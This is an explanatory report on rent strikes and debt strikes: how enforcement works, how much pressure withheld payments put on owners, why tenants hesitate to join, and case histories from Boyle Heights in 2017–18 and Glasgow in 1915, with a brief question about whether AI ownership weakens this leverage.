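# Rent strikes and debt strikes as pressure on asset owners, and whether AI weakens them

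## What rent strikes and debt strikes are

In a rent strike, tenants collectively refuse to pay some or all of their rent until a landlord or a government meets their demands. In a debt strike, borrowers collectively refuse to repay, and declare this publicly, to win cancellation or better terms. In both, people who owe regular payments stop at the same time and offer to resume paying on certain conditions.

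Guzmán and Ill-Raga's history of tenant movements traces rent strikes as far back as the fifteenth century, when an estate's list of arrears included the note "because the tenants refuse to pay". Borrowers adopted the word "strike" much later. Nonprofit Quarterly's *We Owe You Nothing* dates the first student debt strike in the United States to 2015, when a group of for-profit college students calling themselves the Corinthian 15 announced that they would not repay their loans.

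Beautiful Trouble's *Debt strike*, an entry in an activist handbook from the years of the Occupy protests, describes how organisers imagined such a strike would work. Borrowers pledge, openly or in confidence, to stop paying certain bills. Organisers publish a running total, and the signers keep paying until it is large enough to worry the lender. Then they all stop, and perhaps put some of the withheld money into a fund for the campaign. The wait matters because a borrower who stops alone looks to the lender like any other customer who is behind on payments.

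### Default, labour strikes and boycotts

Most people who stop paying are not on strike. Geo News' *Student loan default* (2026) reports that roughly 9.3 million Americans were in default on federal student loans on 30 June 2026. They owed $234 billion, about 14% of the government's $1.7 trillion student loan portfolio. Despite its scale, this was not a debt strike, because the borrowers fell behind one by one, without a common demand, and nobody could offer the government a resumption of payments on their behalf. *Can't Pay, Won't Pay* (2021), a book by the American debtors' organisation Debt Collective, notes that more than a million student debtors default every year and considers what would happen if they refused to pay together.

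For any single person, the difference between being unable to pay and refusing to pay is less clear. Many strikers could not have paid anyway, and organisers of the 2015 strike acknowledged this openly, describing the strike as turning "can't pay" into "won't pay". In a strike, the missed payment comes with a demand that other people are making too.

Workers in a labour strike withhold their work and typically go unpaid, while rent strikers withhold money and keep living in their homes, so the first loss falls on the landlord. But the unpaid rent builds up each month, and the tenant still owes all of it after the strike unless a settlement forgives it. A striking worker may also lose the job. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a striking debtor may lose part of each paycheck, a tax refund or disability benefits, and ends up with damaged credit.

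Workers also have firmer legal ground. France wrote the right to strike into its constitution after 1946 and Spain did so in 1978, and tenants have won nothing so general. Guzmán and Ill-Raga sort European countries and the United States by what a tenant may do about a defective home:

- In most American states, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, among others, the tenant may withhold or reduce rent without asking anyone first.
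- In France, Belgium and Switzerland, among others, the tenant may do so only in extreme cases or with a court's permission.
- In Spain, Italy and Greece, among others, the tenant may not do so at all.

The grouping is rough, since withholding rent and reducing it are different remedies. But even the most generous of these rules cover only problems such as leaks and broken heating. They don't protect a tenant who withholds rent to protest a lawful increase.

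Rent and debt strikers refuse to pay for something they already have, such as the flat they live in or a course they have taken. They have signed a contract to pay for it, so the owner can sue them. Consumer boycotters go without the product they refuse to buy, and no court can make them resume buying it because they never promised to continue. The terms are not always used this way. Residents of South African townships in the 1980s called their refusal to pay rent a boycott, though they stayed in their homes and withheld money that the authorities said they owed.

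### From a missed payment to enforcement

Enforcement means the legal and physical steps by which an owner collects money or retakes property. It includes eviction, foreclosure (the forced sale of a mortgaged home), garnishment (taking a debt out of someone's wages) and disconnection of a service such as electricity. The time these steps take and the number of people besides the owner who have to act depend heavily on the kind of debt.

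When a tenant in New York City misses a rent payment, the landlord may not simply change the locks. Once a person has lived in a home for thirty days, evicting them without going to court is a misdemeanor, according to New York Courts' *Starting a Nonpayment Case Inside NYC*. The landlord must first serve a written demand that lists the months and amounts owed, then wait fourteen days. If the tenant still has not paid, the landlord files a petition with the housing court in the county where the building stands. A clerk checks the papers, and someone other than the landlord delivers them to the tenant, who has ten days to answer. If the tenant does not answer, the landlord can have a city marshal apply to the court for a default judgment and a warrant of eviction. A tenant who answers gets a court date, and if the two sides cannot settle there, a judge tries the case.

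A landlord who wins a judgment must still hire a marshal to evict the tenant, according to New York Courts' *Evicting a Tenant*. The marshal obtains the warrant from the court clerk and delivers a notice of eviction, and the eviction must take place in the daytime on a business day. Before then, the tenant can ask the judge to stop it by proving that the rent was paid or by requesting more time. The minimum periods between the landlord's demand and an application for a default judgment add up to twenty-four days, and a contested case takes longer.

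A tenant who pays everything owed in a nonpayment case gets to stay. Strikers who have set the withheld rent aside can therefore still save their homes at a late stage, but only by giving up the strike. This option isn't available to strikers who have spent the money on food.

A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment has more time. The borrower often hears from a servicer, a company that collects payments for the loan's owner. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss mitigation procedures* (2024), the servicer generally may not send the first foreclosure notice, or make the first court filing, until the loan is more than 120 days delinquent. During those four months the borrower can apply for changed loan terms, a repayment plan or a temporary pause in payments. If a complete application arrives more than 37 days before a foreclosure sale, the servicer has 30 days to evaluate it, though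 it has no duty to offer any particular kind of relief. In some states the servicer then asks a court for a judgment or an order of sale, and in others it can foreclose without a judge. The sale pays down the debt, and the buyer can have the former owner evicted.

A student loan has no collateral to seize, so enforcement targets the borrower's income. *Student Loan Default and Collections*, a guide from the US Education Department's Federal Student Aid office, gives the timetable. After 270 days without a scheduled payment, the loan is in default, and for most borrowers it moves from the ordinary servicer to the department's Default Resolution Group. After 360 days, the government can order an employer to hand over up to 15% of the borrower's disposable pay, which is called garnishment. The Treasury can also keep tax refunds and some federal benefits, including Social Security, through a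 procedure called Treasury offset. The borrower receives written notice and can request a hearing within 30 days to contest garnishment or within 65 days to contest an offset.

The government can do all of this without going to court. Most other consumer lenders must win a court judgment before they can garnish wages, according to Law Commentary's *Education Department Pauses Wage Garnishment and Tax Refund Seizures*. A tenant or credit-card customer can use the court stage to argue their case and slow the process down, but the ordinary student loan timetable has no such stage.

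A creditor can choose not to use these powers, however. The government suspended most collection during the COVID-19 pandemic, then resumed it and took in roughly $500 million, by the education secretary's account. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Education delayed both wage garnishment and Treasury offset, and gave no date for a restart. *Trump admin plans to hire student loan debt collectors* (Blake, 2026) reports that in March the department agreed to move defaulted loans to the Treasury, whose collection programme can use private contractors. An adviser to borrowers interviewed for The Iola Register's *Student loan collections loom for 9 million borrowers* expected collections to begin again in 2027. A delay cancels neither the debt nor the power to collect it, so a borrower who stopped paying and lost no wages during a long pause would take a risk in concluding that refusal was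 safe.

### Who is waiting for the money

The person or firm that sends the bill is often not the one that ultimately depends on the payment. The small landlord is the simplest case. The New York courts offer a free form-filling service to owners of one- or two-family houses and buildings with fewer than five apartments, provided the housing is not rent-regulated. An owner on that scale may need this month's rent to pay this month's mortgage. A company with thousands of apartments can cover one building's missing rent with income from the others.

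The company usually has a lender, because landlords mostly buy buildings with borrowed money. The lender may be a bank that keeps the loan, or it may have sold the loan into a pool that backs bonds issued by a financial firm. A pension fund may hold some of those bonds, so a retired teacher can be living partly on rent paid by strangers in another state. So not every asset owner (a person or institution whose income comes from property, loans or company shares) is a tycoon.

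Long chains like this make it hard for strikers to find someone with the authority to agree to their demands. Mortgage servicers evaluate requests for relief under requirements set by the loan's owner, and the federal rules on loss mitigation give borrowers no right to enforce the agreement between servicer and owner. Tenants who struck at two apartment complexes in the Kansas City area in October 2024 dealt with this by making demands of more than the companies running the buildings. They also made demands of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed firms that finance much of American housing, and of the federal agency that regulates them.

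The state can be the lender, as with the student loans described above, or the landlord. In the Republic of Ireland, more than 35,000 households in social housing took part in rent strikes between 1970 and 1973, which largely ended when the government conceded. A few months of missing rent would not bankrupt a state as it might a small landlord, but a government has to answer to voters.

### Three meanings of "rent"

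Housing rent is what a tenant pays for a home, including the building, its upkeep and its location. Land rent is the part paid for the site alone. Suppose an apartment costs $900 a month to build, finance and maintain wherever it stands. If it rents for $1,000 on the edge of a city and an identical one rents for $2,200 in the centre, the land rent is $100 in the first case and $1,300 in the second. Developers can respond to the higher rent by building more apartments, which may lower what people pay for the building part, but they can't create more sites in the same location.

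Economists also use "rent" more broadly, for income someone receives because a thing is scarce, beyond what it would take to keep it in supply. Land rent is one example, and famous singers and holders of valuable patents also earn rent in this sense.

In a housing rent strike, tenants withhold payment for both the building and the land under it, because a single bill covers both. The shares vary, with farm tenants on a country estate paying mainly for land and tenants in a tower on cheap ground paying mainly for the building. This split matters for forecasts of owners' incomes because new technology could make construction much cheaper without adding any land to a city centre.

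### What strikers want

Strikers may want concessions from the owner, such as lower rent, repairs, a cancelled debt or an end to eviction cases, or changes in the law, such as a cap on rents or a ban on certain loan terms. Often they want both. The Kansas City tenants asked for collectively bargained leases and also for national rent caps, which no landlord can grant. When the strike ended in June 2025, they had won building improvements, rent discounts and the dismissal of eviction cases, but no national cap.

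An owner's refusal can push a dispute from the first aim towards the second. In 1901 tenants on Baron de Freyne's estate in rural Ireland stopped paying rent. Landlords and tenants' advocates took up the dispute at a conference in 1902, which prepared the way for the Wyndham Land Act of 1903. Guzmán and Ill-Raga credit that act with ending landlordism in Ireland, and they treat the laws governing private renting as the result of earlier tenant struggles. The dates fit this account well in Scotland, where rent control arrived in 1915, the year of the Glasgow strike, but less well in Spain, where it arrived in 1920, eleven years before the Barcelona strike they describe. Other causes must have contributed in Spain.

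When the state is the creditor, the two aims partly merge, because the state could forgive the debt and also writes the rules for collecting it.

When strikers want a concession from a private owner, their pressure depends on that owner needing the money. Suppose AI systems, and the machines they run, produced most of what an economy sells, and the wealthy and powerful drew their income from owning those systems instead of from the population's rent and loan payments. A month of unpaid rent might then cost them very little, and automated enforcement might make it cheaper to evict the tenants who withheld it. This outcome is not certain. The same people might still own the housing, land might become a larger part of their wealth, and a strike meant to change the law puts pressure on politicians as well as owners. Still, the possibility gives tenants and debtors more reason than they had in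 the past to ask how much pressure refusing to pay would exert if the powerful stopped depending on the payments.

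## How collective nonpayment puts pressure on landlords and lenders

A rent strike puts pressure on landlords largely because of when their own bills fall due. A hypothetical building of 100 flats, each rented for $1,500 a month, brings in $150,000 a month. Running costs such as repairs, insurance and taxes come to $60,000 and the mortgage costs $70,000, which leaves the owner $20,000.

That $20,000 is 13.3% of the rent. If thirteen tenants withhold all their rent, the owner ends the month with $500. If a fourteenth joins them, the owner is $1,000 short.

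| Share of rent withheld | Rent received | Left after costs and mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $20,000 |
| 10% | $135,000 | $5,000 |
| 13.3% | $130,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $112,500 | –$17,500 |
| 50% | $75,000 | –$55,000 |

Mortgage payments are the main reason lost rent leaves this owner short of money. Without the loan, the owner could lose 60% of the rent before running short.

Owners also expect some tenants not to pay. In *The Housing Question* (1872), Friedrich Engels wrote that rent has to cover repairs, empty periods and an average amount of bad debt. If $7,500 of the building's running costs is an allowance for unpaid rent, and nobody else falls behind that month, the strike has to reach 18.3% before the owner feels it.

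### How an owner can hold out

With $165,000 in reserve, the owner could cover three months of a strike that withheld 50% of the rent. After that, the owner might stop paying the mortgage. The remaining $75,000 of rent would still cover the running costs, with $15,000 to spare, but the lender would be missing $70,000 a month. A patient lender might refinance the loan on easier terms. If the new payment were $50,000 a month, the owner could lose up to 26.7% of the rent without running short.

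The owner could also sell the building, but a buyer who knows about the strike would probably pay less. The building earns $1.08 million a year before the mortgage, so a buyer who wants a 6% annual return would pay $18 million for it. If that buyer expected a quarter of the rent never to arrive, the price would fall to $10.5 million. The reduction would be much smaller if the buyer expected to evict all the strikers within a year. In *What is the rent strike?*, Christopher Long (2026), a tenant organiser in the United States, argues that late mortgage payments, refinancing and sale all depend on somebody expecting future rent, and that a well-publicised strike makes that rent less likely.

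Strikers have most reason to fear that the owner will evict them and relet their flats at a higher rent. Suppose half the tenants strike for six months, which costs the owner $450,000, and the owner then evicts them and relets their flats at $2,000 a month. The building now earns $25,000 a month more than before the strike, so the owner recovers the loss in a year and a half, leaving aside legal fees and the weeks the flats stand empty. A strike is therefore weakest where tenants pay well below the market rent, and these are often the places where tenants most need to keep their homes.

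An owner can't relet a flat until the tenant has left, which can take a long time. In Germany, landlords can begin legal action after two months of arrears, but in practice they wait more than a year for an eviction, according to Tagiew's *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020). Large numbers of cases may lengthen the wait. *Feedback Dynamics of the Low-Income Rental Housing Market* (2022), a model of how tenants and landlords responded to the COVID-19 crisis, includes a loop in which many eviction filings slow the processing of each one. The delay gives tenants time to catch up or agree a payment plan.

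In the same model, landlords who fall behind on their mortgages become more likely to file for eviction. The evictions empty flats, which cuts the landlords' income again and puts them further behind. The model concerns tenants in financial trouble rather than strikers, but the mechanism should apply to both. Owners who are short of cash have reason both to settle and to evict, and which they choose probably depends on how quickly the courts work and how easily they could relet the flats.

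### How much of an owner's income is at stake

A simple formula helps to compare owners of different kinds:

**share of income lost = h × k × (1 − r)**

In the formula, h is the household payment share, the fraction of the owner's income that comes from ordinary households' rent and debt payments. The variable k is the fraction of those payments that people withhold, and r is the fraction of the withheld money that the owner later recovers. The formula is an illustration created for this report, not an established measure.

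For an owner whose entire income comes from the invented building, h is 1. If half the rent goes unpaid and is never recovered, that owner loses 50% of the income due during the strike. If the owner later recovers 80% of the arrears, the loss falls to 10%. With the same recovery, an investor who gets a tenth of their income from buildings like this one, as a wealthy person with many other holdings might, loses 1%.

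The formula leaves out timing. An owner who will eventually recover most of the rent may still be unable to pay this month's mortgage, so a strike can succeed before the rent is recovered. The formula also measures income rather than profit. In the invented building, a 13.3% loss of income wipes out the owner's whole surplus.

### Why tenants hesitate to join

Suppose a rent strike would win a $100 monthly reduction for every flat in a building. A tenant who kept paying during the strike would get the same reduction without risking eviction, and one tenant's choice hardly changes the odds of winning. If every tenant reasons this way, nobody strikes, even though all of them would have been better off if enough had.

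Game theorists call this an n-person prisoners' dilemma. Bengtsson (1998), in *Tenants' Dilemma*, used it to study tenant participation and concluded that successes need explaining, since the theory predicts failure. He looked for an explanation in the histories of 26 Swedish housing estates. In most of the estates where cooperation had lasted, Bengtsson (2000), in *Solving the tenants' dilemma*, found a norm of taking part when one's help was needed and useful. On some estates, people also took part because others did. Economic rewards for individuals mattered less. People who took part whatever the others did played an important role during the critical period when cooperation was taking hold. These tenants were not risking their homes, though, so such norms would have to be stronger to sustain a rent strike.

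Risk also changes as more people join. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this with thresholds. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, according to Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He gives strikes as one example, since being one of only a few strikers is costly, and he expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. If s(t) is the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

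s(t + 1) = F(s(t)),

and the movement stops growing when F(s) = s.

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people, which matches the invented building. One tenant will strike alone, one will join if one other person has, one needs two others, and so on up to ninety-nine. The first striker brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually everyone joins. But if the tenant who needs ten others instead needs eleven, the strike stops at ten people, because nobody left will join a strike of that size. Those ten withhold $15,000, which the owner's surplus can absorb. This small change in one tenant turns a strike that could bankrupt the owner into one too small to justify the strikers' risk.

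Real groups may be less fragile than that. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the model's outcome less sensitive to such gaps. In the building, one tenant who joined on impulse would be enough to restart the strike. Pledges like those Beautiful Trouble recommends for debt strikes also help, because a tenant with a threshold of fifty can sign before fifty people have taken the risk.

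Striking in large numbers protects people only as long as the owner has to act against all of them. If fifty tenants strike and the owner can evict five and frighten the rest into paying, breaking the strike costs a tenth as much as evicting all fifty.

### When the creditor is a lender

A landlord provides housing month by month and loses the rent for any unpaid month unless the landlord can collect the arrears. A lender has already handed over the money and holds a claim, a legal right to repayment. Missed payments don't cancel the claim, and interest may increase it.

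A lender can also sell the unpaid loans. Suppose strikers owe a bank $1 million, and the bank sells their loans to a collection firm for $200,000. The bank has lost $800,000, which may be enough to make it more careful about whom it lends to. But the strikers still owe $1 million, and the firm profits, before its costs, from anything it collects above $200,000, so it may pursue them with more determination than the bank did. A landlord can similarly pass a rent strike on to a buyer by selling the building, but the strikers still occupy it.

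If a debt strike threatened to bring down a large bank, the government might rescue it to protect depositors and other banks, as the American government rescued large banks in 2008. The rescue would replace the bank's missing income, but borrowers would still owe their debts. The strikers would then need to persuade the government that helping borrowers was a better use of public money.

Rent strikes can also put pressure on lenders. In the invented building, almost 47% of each rent payment goes to the bank. Long cites the geographer FTC Manning, who argues that mortgages pass rent from tenants straight to the banks and make small landlords "mere conduits". If that is right, a lender may have more to lose from a long strike than the landlord.

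### Whether a rent strike cuts off profit at its source

Long's main claim is that rent strikes resemble labour strikes more than consumer boycotts, and are therefore more powerful than many organisers assume. He bases this on Marx's theory of value, in which a product is worth the average labour time needed to make it. In his example, a fast-food worker produces $400 of food in an eight-hour day and receives $100, the cost of living for that day. The employer keeps the remaining $300, which Marx called surplus value. When workers strike, they stop producing this surplus, which is the source of the employer's profit.

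A car dealer makes money by reselling cars that factory workers have already made. If customers boycott the dealer, the cars keep their value, and the dealer can wait or sell them to someone else. Long concludes that a boycott blocks profit only at the last stage, the sale.

Land is hard for this theory to explain because nobody's labour produced it. Long uses what Marxists call monopoly rent to solve this problem. Landlords can charge far more than upkeep costs because people need homes, and landlords control a limited supply and can keep flats off the market. Tenants then have to spend more of their working day earning the rent. On this account, the landlord's profit comes from value that tenants produce at work, and strikers are refusing to hand it over.

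Engels had rejected the comparison between tenants and workers. A follower of the French socialist Proudhon had written that the tenant stands to the house owner as the worker stands to the capitalist, and Engels called this "totally untrue". He argued that the tenant is a buyer who uses money already earned to purchase the temporary use of a home. In his view, even a landlord who overcharges only transfers existing value, whereas an employer gets new value from the worker.

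Long accepts that tenants, as tenants, produce no surplus value. Engels and Long are partly answering different questions, since Engels asks where value is created and Long asks whose payments the landlord cannot do without. Engels's point is still a problem for Long's argument, because shoppers, like tenants, pay with wages they have earned. So the contrast between rent strikes and boycotts has to rest on the dealer's stock of cars, which holds its value while customers stay away.

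Readers who reject Marx's theory of value can still accept much of the conclusion, because rent strikers stay where they are. If fifty tenants boycotted the invented building by moving out, the owner could advertise their flats the next day, but the owner would have to evict strikers first. This difference seems more important than the owner's inability to store an unpaid month in a flat and sell it later, as a dealer can store a car. Hotels can't store unsold nights either, so that inability doesn't distinguish a rent strike from a boycott. If this explanation is right, the strength of a rent strike depends heavily on how long an eviction takes.

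It also shows that Long overstates his case when he writes that landlords depend on tenants alone and so "have no recourse" against a rent strike. Landlords need tenants, but not necessarily their current ones, and Long himself describes landlords replacing people with newcomers who can pay more. The analogy with labour still holds, because employers can replace strikers too, but rent strikes would then share this well-known weakness of labour strikes as well as their strength. American employers are even allowed to replace strikers permanently, as Gowing notes in *Rent Strikes and Tenant Power* (2022), a law review article on how legislation could support rent strikes.

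### The argument from domination

Another defence of rent strikes does not rely on a theory of profit. In *Rent Strikes as a Righteous Form of Resistance*, the political scientist Shai Karp argues that landlords dominate tenants, meaning that they can set the terms on which tenants live without the tenants having any say. Karp thinks that Sentinel Real Estate, the owner of one of the Kansas City buildings where tenants struck in 2024, misdescribed this relationship when it said that the strikers "have failed to meet their obligations per their lease agreements".

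A landlord's power over tenants comes partly from the housing system, since people who can't afford to buy must rent or go without shelter, and tenants in eviction court rarely have a lawyer. It is also personal, because a landlord can enter the home, monitor who visits and leave repairs undone. Karp draws on the political theorist Alex Gourevitch's defence of labour strikes as resistance to domination by employers, and concludes that a rent strike is a political act as well as an economic one. Guzmán and Ill-Raga argue that the lease disguises this power by presenting landlord and tenant as free and equal parties.

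Karp argues that more housing would not solve the problem, even if it let tenants leave a bad landlord, because moving is expensive and exhausting and separates people from those they rely on. He adds that extra flats would do nothing about unfair court procedures. He is right about the burdens of moving, though a landlord surrounded by vacant flats would surely have to behave better than one with a waiting list.

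Even if Karp is right, his argument shows only that a strike can be justified, not that it will work. An owner who barely needs the rent can dominate tenants as thoroughly as one who depends on it, so tenants could lose their leverage while still having the same grievance.

### Small owners and delayed repairs

Critics can also object to whom a strike hurts. If the invented building were a single rented house with the same proportions, a tenant who stopped paying would leave the owner $1,300 short in the first month. Tagiew argues that small landlords are more exposed than large ones to tenants with uncertain finances, and that insurance against lost rent covers only tenants with clearly verifiable incomes and credit scores. In his game-theoretic model, slow evictions can make it unprofitable for a small landlord to accept a tenant with a low credit score. If he is right, slow evictions also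 hurt poorer people looking for a home.

A rent strike against a single landlord needs several tenants, so the owner of one house is an unlikely target. But when a whole neighbourhood strikes, small owners lose their rent along with large ones. Strikers could exempt small owners or settle with them early, though this would make the strike smaller.

An owner may still be able to pay for repairs during a rent strike. With 50% of rent withheld, the invented building still takes in $75,000 against running costs of $60,000. The owner and the lender decide whether the remaining money goes to repairs or the mortgage. Strikers can also pay the withheld rent into escrow, where a third party holds it until the dispute ends, so that it is available for repairs after a settlement. Tenants often strike because repairs have already stopped. The Kansas City tenants had put up with broken plumbing, pests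 and mold before they withheld any rent. But if a boiler fails in the third month of a strike, an owner with no cash may be unable to replace it.

### Boyle Heights

A strike in Los Angeles in 2017 and 2018 tested several of these arguments. At the end of 2016, the landlord Frank "BJ" Turner bought a building of 25 flats near Mariachi Plaza in Boyle Heights, where mariachi musicians gather to find work. Within weeks he had raised the rent on seven flats by 60 to 80%, according to Streetsblog L.A.'s *Boyle Heights Tenants, Mariachis Celebrate Victory over Exorbitant Rent Hikes* (2018). One musician's rent rose from $1,020 to $1,825, as PBS SoCal's *Mariachi Plaza Development and Its Effect on Local Vendors* reports. The building dated from the 1980s, too recent for the city's rent control to apply.

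At first the tenants kept paying their old rent and asked for a meeting. Turner returned their cheques two months in a row, perhaps because accepting them might have looked like agreeing to the old rent. He then offered to meet tenants individually, but they refused. After he sent eviction notices, neighbours whose rent hadn't gone up joined in, and from July 2017 thirteen households withheld rent together.

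José Sanchez, who had lived there for 22 years, joined the strike because he expected the same rent increase sooner or later. He told The LAnd, in *The Rent Strike That Sparked a Movement*, that he thought Turner had raised only a few rents to divide the tenants, and he admitted that the strikers were afraid of losing. In the threshold model, expecting to be next reduced the number of other strikers he needed before he would join.

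For months the strike led to court dates but no meeting with Turner. In December the tenants and their supporters camped outside his house on the other side of the city and told his neighbours what he was doing. He asked a court to stop the protests, then agreed to meet. The February 2018 settlement raised the rent by 14%, limited later increases to 5% a year and gave the tenants 42-month leases, repairs and a promise of further collective negotiation. The musician's rent of $1,020 would have risen to about $1,163, and to about $1,282 after two more increases at the 5% limit, still more than $500 below what Turner had demanded.

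Accounts of the back rent differ. Gowing writes that the tenants agreed to repay part of it, while Knock LA, a local news site, reports that Turner forgave it. Streetsblog L.A. reports that the 14% increase was meant to make up for it and the tenants owed nothing extra, which might be the arrangement the other two describe. If the flats had similar rents, k was about 0.52 for nine months, and r was probably close to zero.

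Free riding seems to have been less of a problem than the tenants' dilemma would suggest. Thirteen of the 25 households had gone on strike, and the same number signed the collective agreement, so at least some of the gains went to people who had taken the risk.

Gowing finds that the tenants had no strong legal basis for withholding rent, and she credits their survival to media attention, the pickets and the inconvenience of evicting so many households at once. Tenants and organisers also credited more than the lost rent. Sanchez thought that Turner was embarrassed in front of his neighbours and may have balked at the cost of going to court. Elizabeth Blaney, an organiser of the strike, believed that several pressures had worked together, and that meeting the tenants may have softened him. She told L.A. Taco that the agreement was unique in her 23 years of organising tenants in the city.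 Few other strikers can count on a landlord who lives close enough to picket, or on musicians to play at their rallies.

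## Blocking evictions: Glasgow in 1915 and the strikes in New York, Buenos Aires, Veracruz and Barcelona

Evicting the Boyle Heights strikers would have taken months in court, and that delay helped them. In Glasgow in 1915 a judge could order a family out within 48 hours, so tenants had to create the delay themselves. They crowded the stairs and the street whenever officers came to evict someone. Tenants in New York, Buenos Aires, Veracruz and Barcelona also blocked evictions in the early twentieth century, and their governments responded very differently.

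### Rising rents in wartime Glasgow

Housebuilding in Glasgow had been falling behind demand since about 1911, according to *The Glasgow Rent Strikes, 1915* (McQueen, 2017), a history thesis that draws heavily on local newspapers. The First World War then brought thousands of workers to the city's shipyards and munitions works while taking men and materials away from housebuilding. Hansard (1915), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in February 1915 the Labour MP George Barnes asked the Prime Minister about a meeting at which the Glasgow House Owners' Association had declared that this was the time to raise rents. By September, Barnes put the increases on small homes at £1 to £3 a year (Hansard, 1915). In some districts, increases reached 25%, according to *Rent Unrest* (Gray, 2018), the introduction to a book on British and Irish housing struggles.

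Owners' costs were also rising. The government was paying 4½% on its War Loan, and in July Hansard recorded a complaint that Glasgow's main law agents were raising mortgage interest from 4% to 4½%. This added £1 a year to the interest on a £200 mortgage, as much as the smallest rent increase Barnes described.

Most tenants dealt with a factor, an agent who collected the rent for the owner and took tenants to court. Opposition began with petitions and meetings, many of them organised by the Glasgow Women's Housing Association. The association was founded in 1914 with help from the Independent Labour Party (ILP), a socialist party with members on the city council. In April and May 1915, factors raised the rent on 264 tenement homes near two shipyards in Govan, and 260 tenants refused to pay the increase.

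Many strikers, perhaps most, kept offering the old rent. Cards in their windows read "Rent Strike against Increase. We are not removing". In September a group of women posted rent at the pre-war rate to their factor, who sent an agent to give it back, much as Turner would return his tenants' cheques a century later. The women threw flour and peasemeal (ground dried peas) at the agent and chased him out of the street.

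### How tenants stopped evictions

In June, a factor in the Shettleston district took a Mrs McHugh to court over arrears of less than £1. Her husband, a miner, was lying wounded in a military hospital in France, and two of the five children at home were seriously ill. His union offered to pay the arrears, but the sheriff (a local judge in Scotland) gave her 48 hours to leave. A crowd gathered to keep the order from reaching her. Then 500 women volunteered to guard the house, and the police advised the sheriff's officers not to enforce the warrant.

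By October, women in several districts had made this kind of defence routine. One of them sat at the entrance to the tenement with a bell while the others got on with their housework. When she saw officers coming, she rang the bell and the others ran out with flour bombs. This suited the tenements well because officers came in the daytime, when most of the men were at work, and only one person had to keep watch. In Dundee, which had its own rent agitation, carters refused to move evicted tenants' furniture.

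The strike grew quickly after the summer. In September, Barnes spoke of more than a thousand tenants who would not or could not pay the increases. *Forward*, the ILP's weekly paper, reported 5,000 families at the start of October, 10,000 by the end of the month and 25,000 tenants by mid-November. Later histories mostly give 20,000 to 25,000, and a parliamentary motion by the MP Stephens (2015) gives 30,000 households. Patrick Dollan, who wrote for *Forward*, also helped organise the strike, so the paper's figures are the movement's own.

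McQueen objects to accounts of the strike as spontaneous. The ILP had campaigned on housing for years and had links with the trades council, the co-operative societies and the shop stewards. When women in one street needed help, they could reach people across the city who already knew each other.

### The court case of 17 November 1915

Courts could still order evictions, even if crowds could stop officers from carrying them out. On 12 October, nine strikers from Partick appeared in the Small Debt Court. Their lawyer argued that a munitions worker who lost his home could not take time off or get the certificate he needed to work for another employer. The sheriff adjourned the cases of the six munitions workers and granted eviction warrants against the other three. One of the three was Andrew Hood, a leader of the Partick strike, and about 2,000 people gathered outside his home to keep the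 officers out.

In November the Partick factor Daniel Nicholson summoned 18 tenants to court, 15 of them shipyard or munitions workers. He hoped the sheriff would treat their unpaid rent as an ordinary debt and have it deducted from their wages. The women who used bells to resist evictions could not stop a wage deduction, but going after wages also brought the dispute into the workplace, where the men had more power than they had at home.

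David Lloyd George, then Minister of Munitions, asked Nicholson's solicitor on 16 November to drop or postpone the cases while Parliament dealt with rents. Nicholson refused. The tenants didn't want a postponement either, and they arrived at court the next day with a crowd that included shipyard and engineering workers who had stopped work to support them. Fevre's essay on Glasgow's radical politics in these years, *Does Red Clydeside Really Matter Any More?*, gives estimates of the crowd's size ranging from 4,000, the figure in *Forward*, to 15,000.

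Before the hearing, Sheriff Lee agreed to meet workers' delegates. The socialist paper Vanguard printed their conversation the following month as *Workers' Deputation to the Sheriff* (1915). The first speaker came from the Dalmuir shipyard, which employed more than 8,000 people. He said the workers there had stayed on the job under protest and would stop if the tenants lost. Britain could not do without these workers, he added, but "the country can do without the factors". A delegate from an engine shop said his colleagues had decided only by a small majority to send a deputation instead of all walking out.

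The sheriff suggested adjourning the cases, since a new law might be only a week away. The delegates wanted a decision that day, which they thought would prompt the government to act. The sheriff replied that the government would be moved by "that horrible thought of industrial strife", not by his ruling. Nicholson's side then dropped the cases, and on 18 November the government promised legislation.

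Some popular versions of the story differ from this account. *Glaswegian Women Campaign for Rent Control, Scotland, 1915*, an entry in a database of nonviolent campaigns, gives the number of defendants as 49. In Stephens's motion, the sheriff telephones "Prime Minister David Lloyd George", who did not become prime minister until December 1916. *Vanguard* mentions no telephone call, and the *Glasgow Herald* reported at the time that Lloyd George had approached Nicholson's solicitor the day before.

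### What the Rent Restriction Act froze

The law's full title was the Increase of Rent and Mortgage Interest (War Restrictions) Act 1915. The bill was probably introduced on 25 November, the date McQueen gives and the starting date in the bill's text. Gray gives 28 November, but that was a Sunday. The bill became law by royal assent on 23 December, when Hansard records the Speaker reporting the assent to the House of Commons, rather than on 25 December, as Gray has it.

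The Act set a standard rent for each home, normally the rent on 3 August 1914, the day before Britain entered the war. Any amount above it was "irrecoverable", so a landlord could ask for it but could not win it in court. Charging more was not a crime. Hansard (1916) records Walter Long, the minister responsible, telling an MP that the Act did not authorise prosecutions. From then on, tenants could lawfully pay the old rent and refuse the rest, as the strikers had been doing.

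The Act covered unfurnished homes whose annual rent or rateable value (the official value used for local taxes) was no more than £35 in London, £30 in Scotland and £26 elsewhere. The Spectator reported that the original bill would have applied only in certain areas, with limits of £30 in London and £21 elsewhere. The government extended it to the whole country because complaints came from so many places. In the House of Lords, Earl St Aldwyn objected that nobody on a weekly wage in the countryside lived in a house worth £26 a year.

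A court could no longer evict a tenant who paid the permitted rent and kept to the other terms of the tenancy, except for reasons such as damage to the property or the landlord's reasonable need for it. The clauses printed in Hansard also froze mortgage interest and barred most lenders from calling in a loan while the owner kept up the interest and repairs. This gave owners with frozen rents some relief from rising interest, at their lenders' expense. Owners could still raise rents to cover higher local taxes, or raise the yearly rent by up to 6% of what they had spent on improvements.

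Gray writes that rents only stopped rising above pre-war levels and did not fall. That is true of homes whose rent had not changed since August 1914, but rents that had gone up returned to the old level from 25 November. The Act did not cancel increases that had fallen due before then, so a landlord could still legally claim them from a striker.

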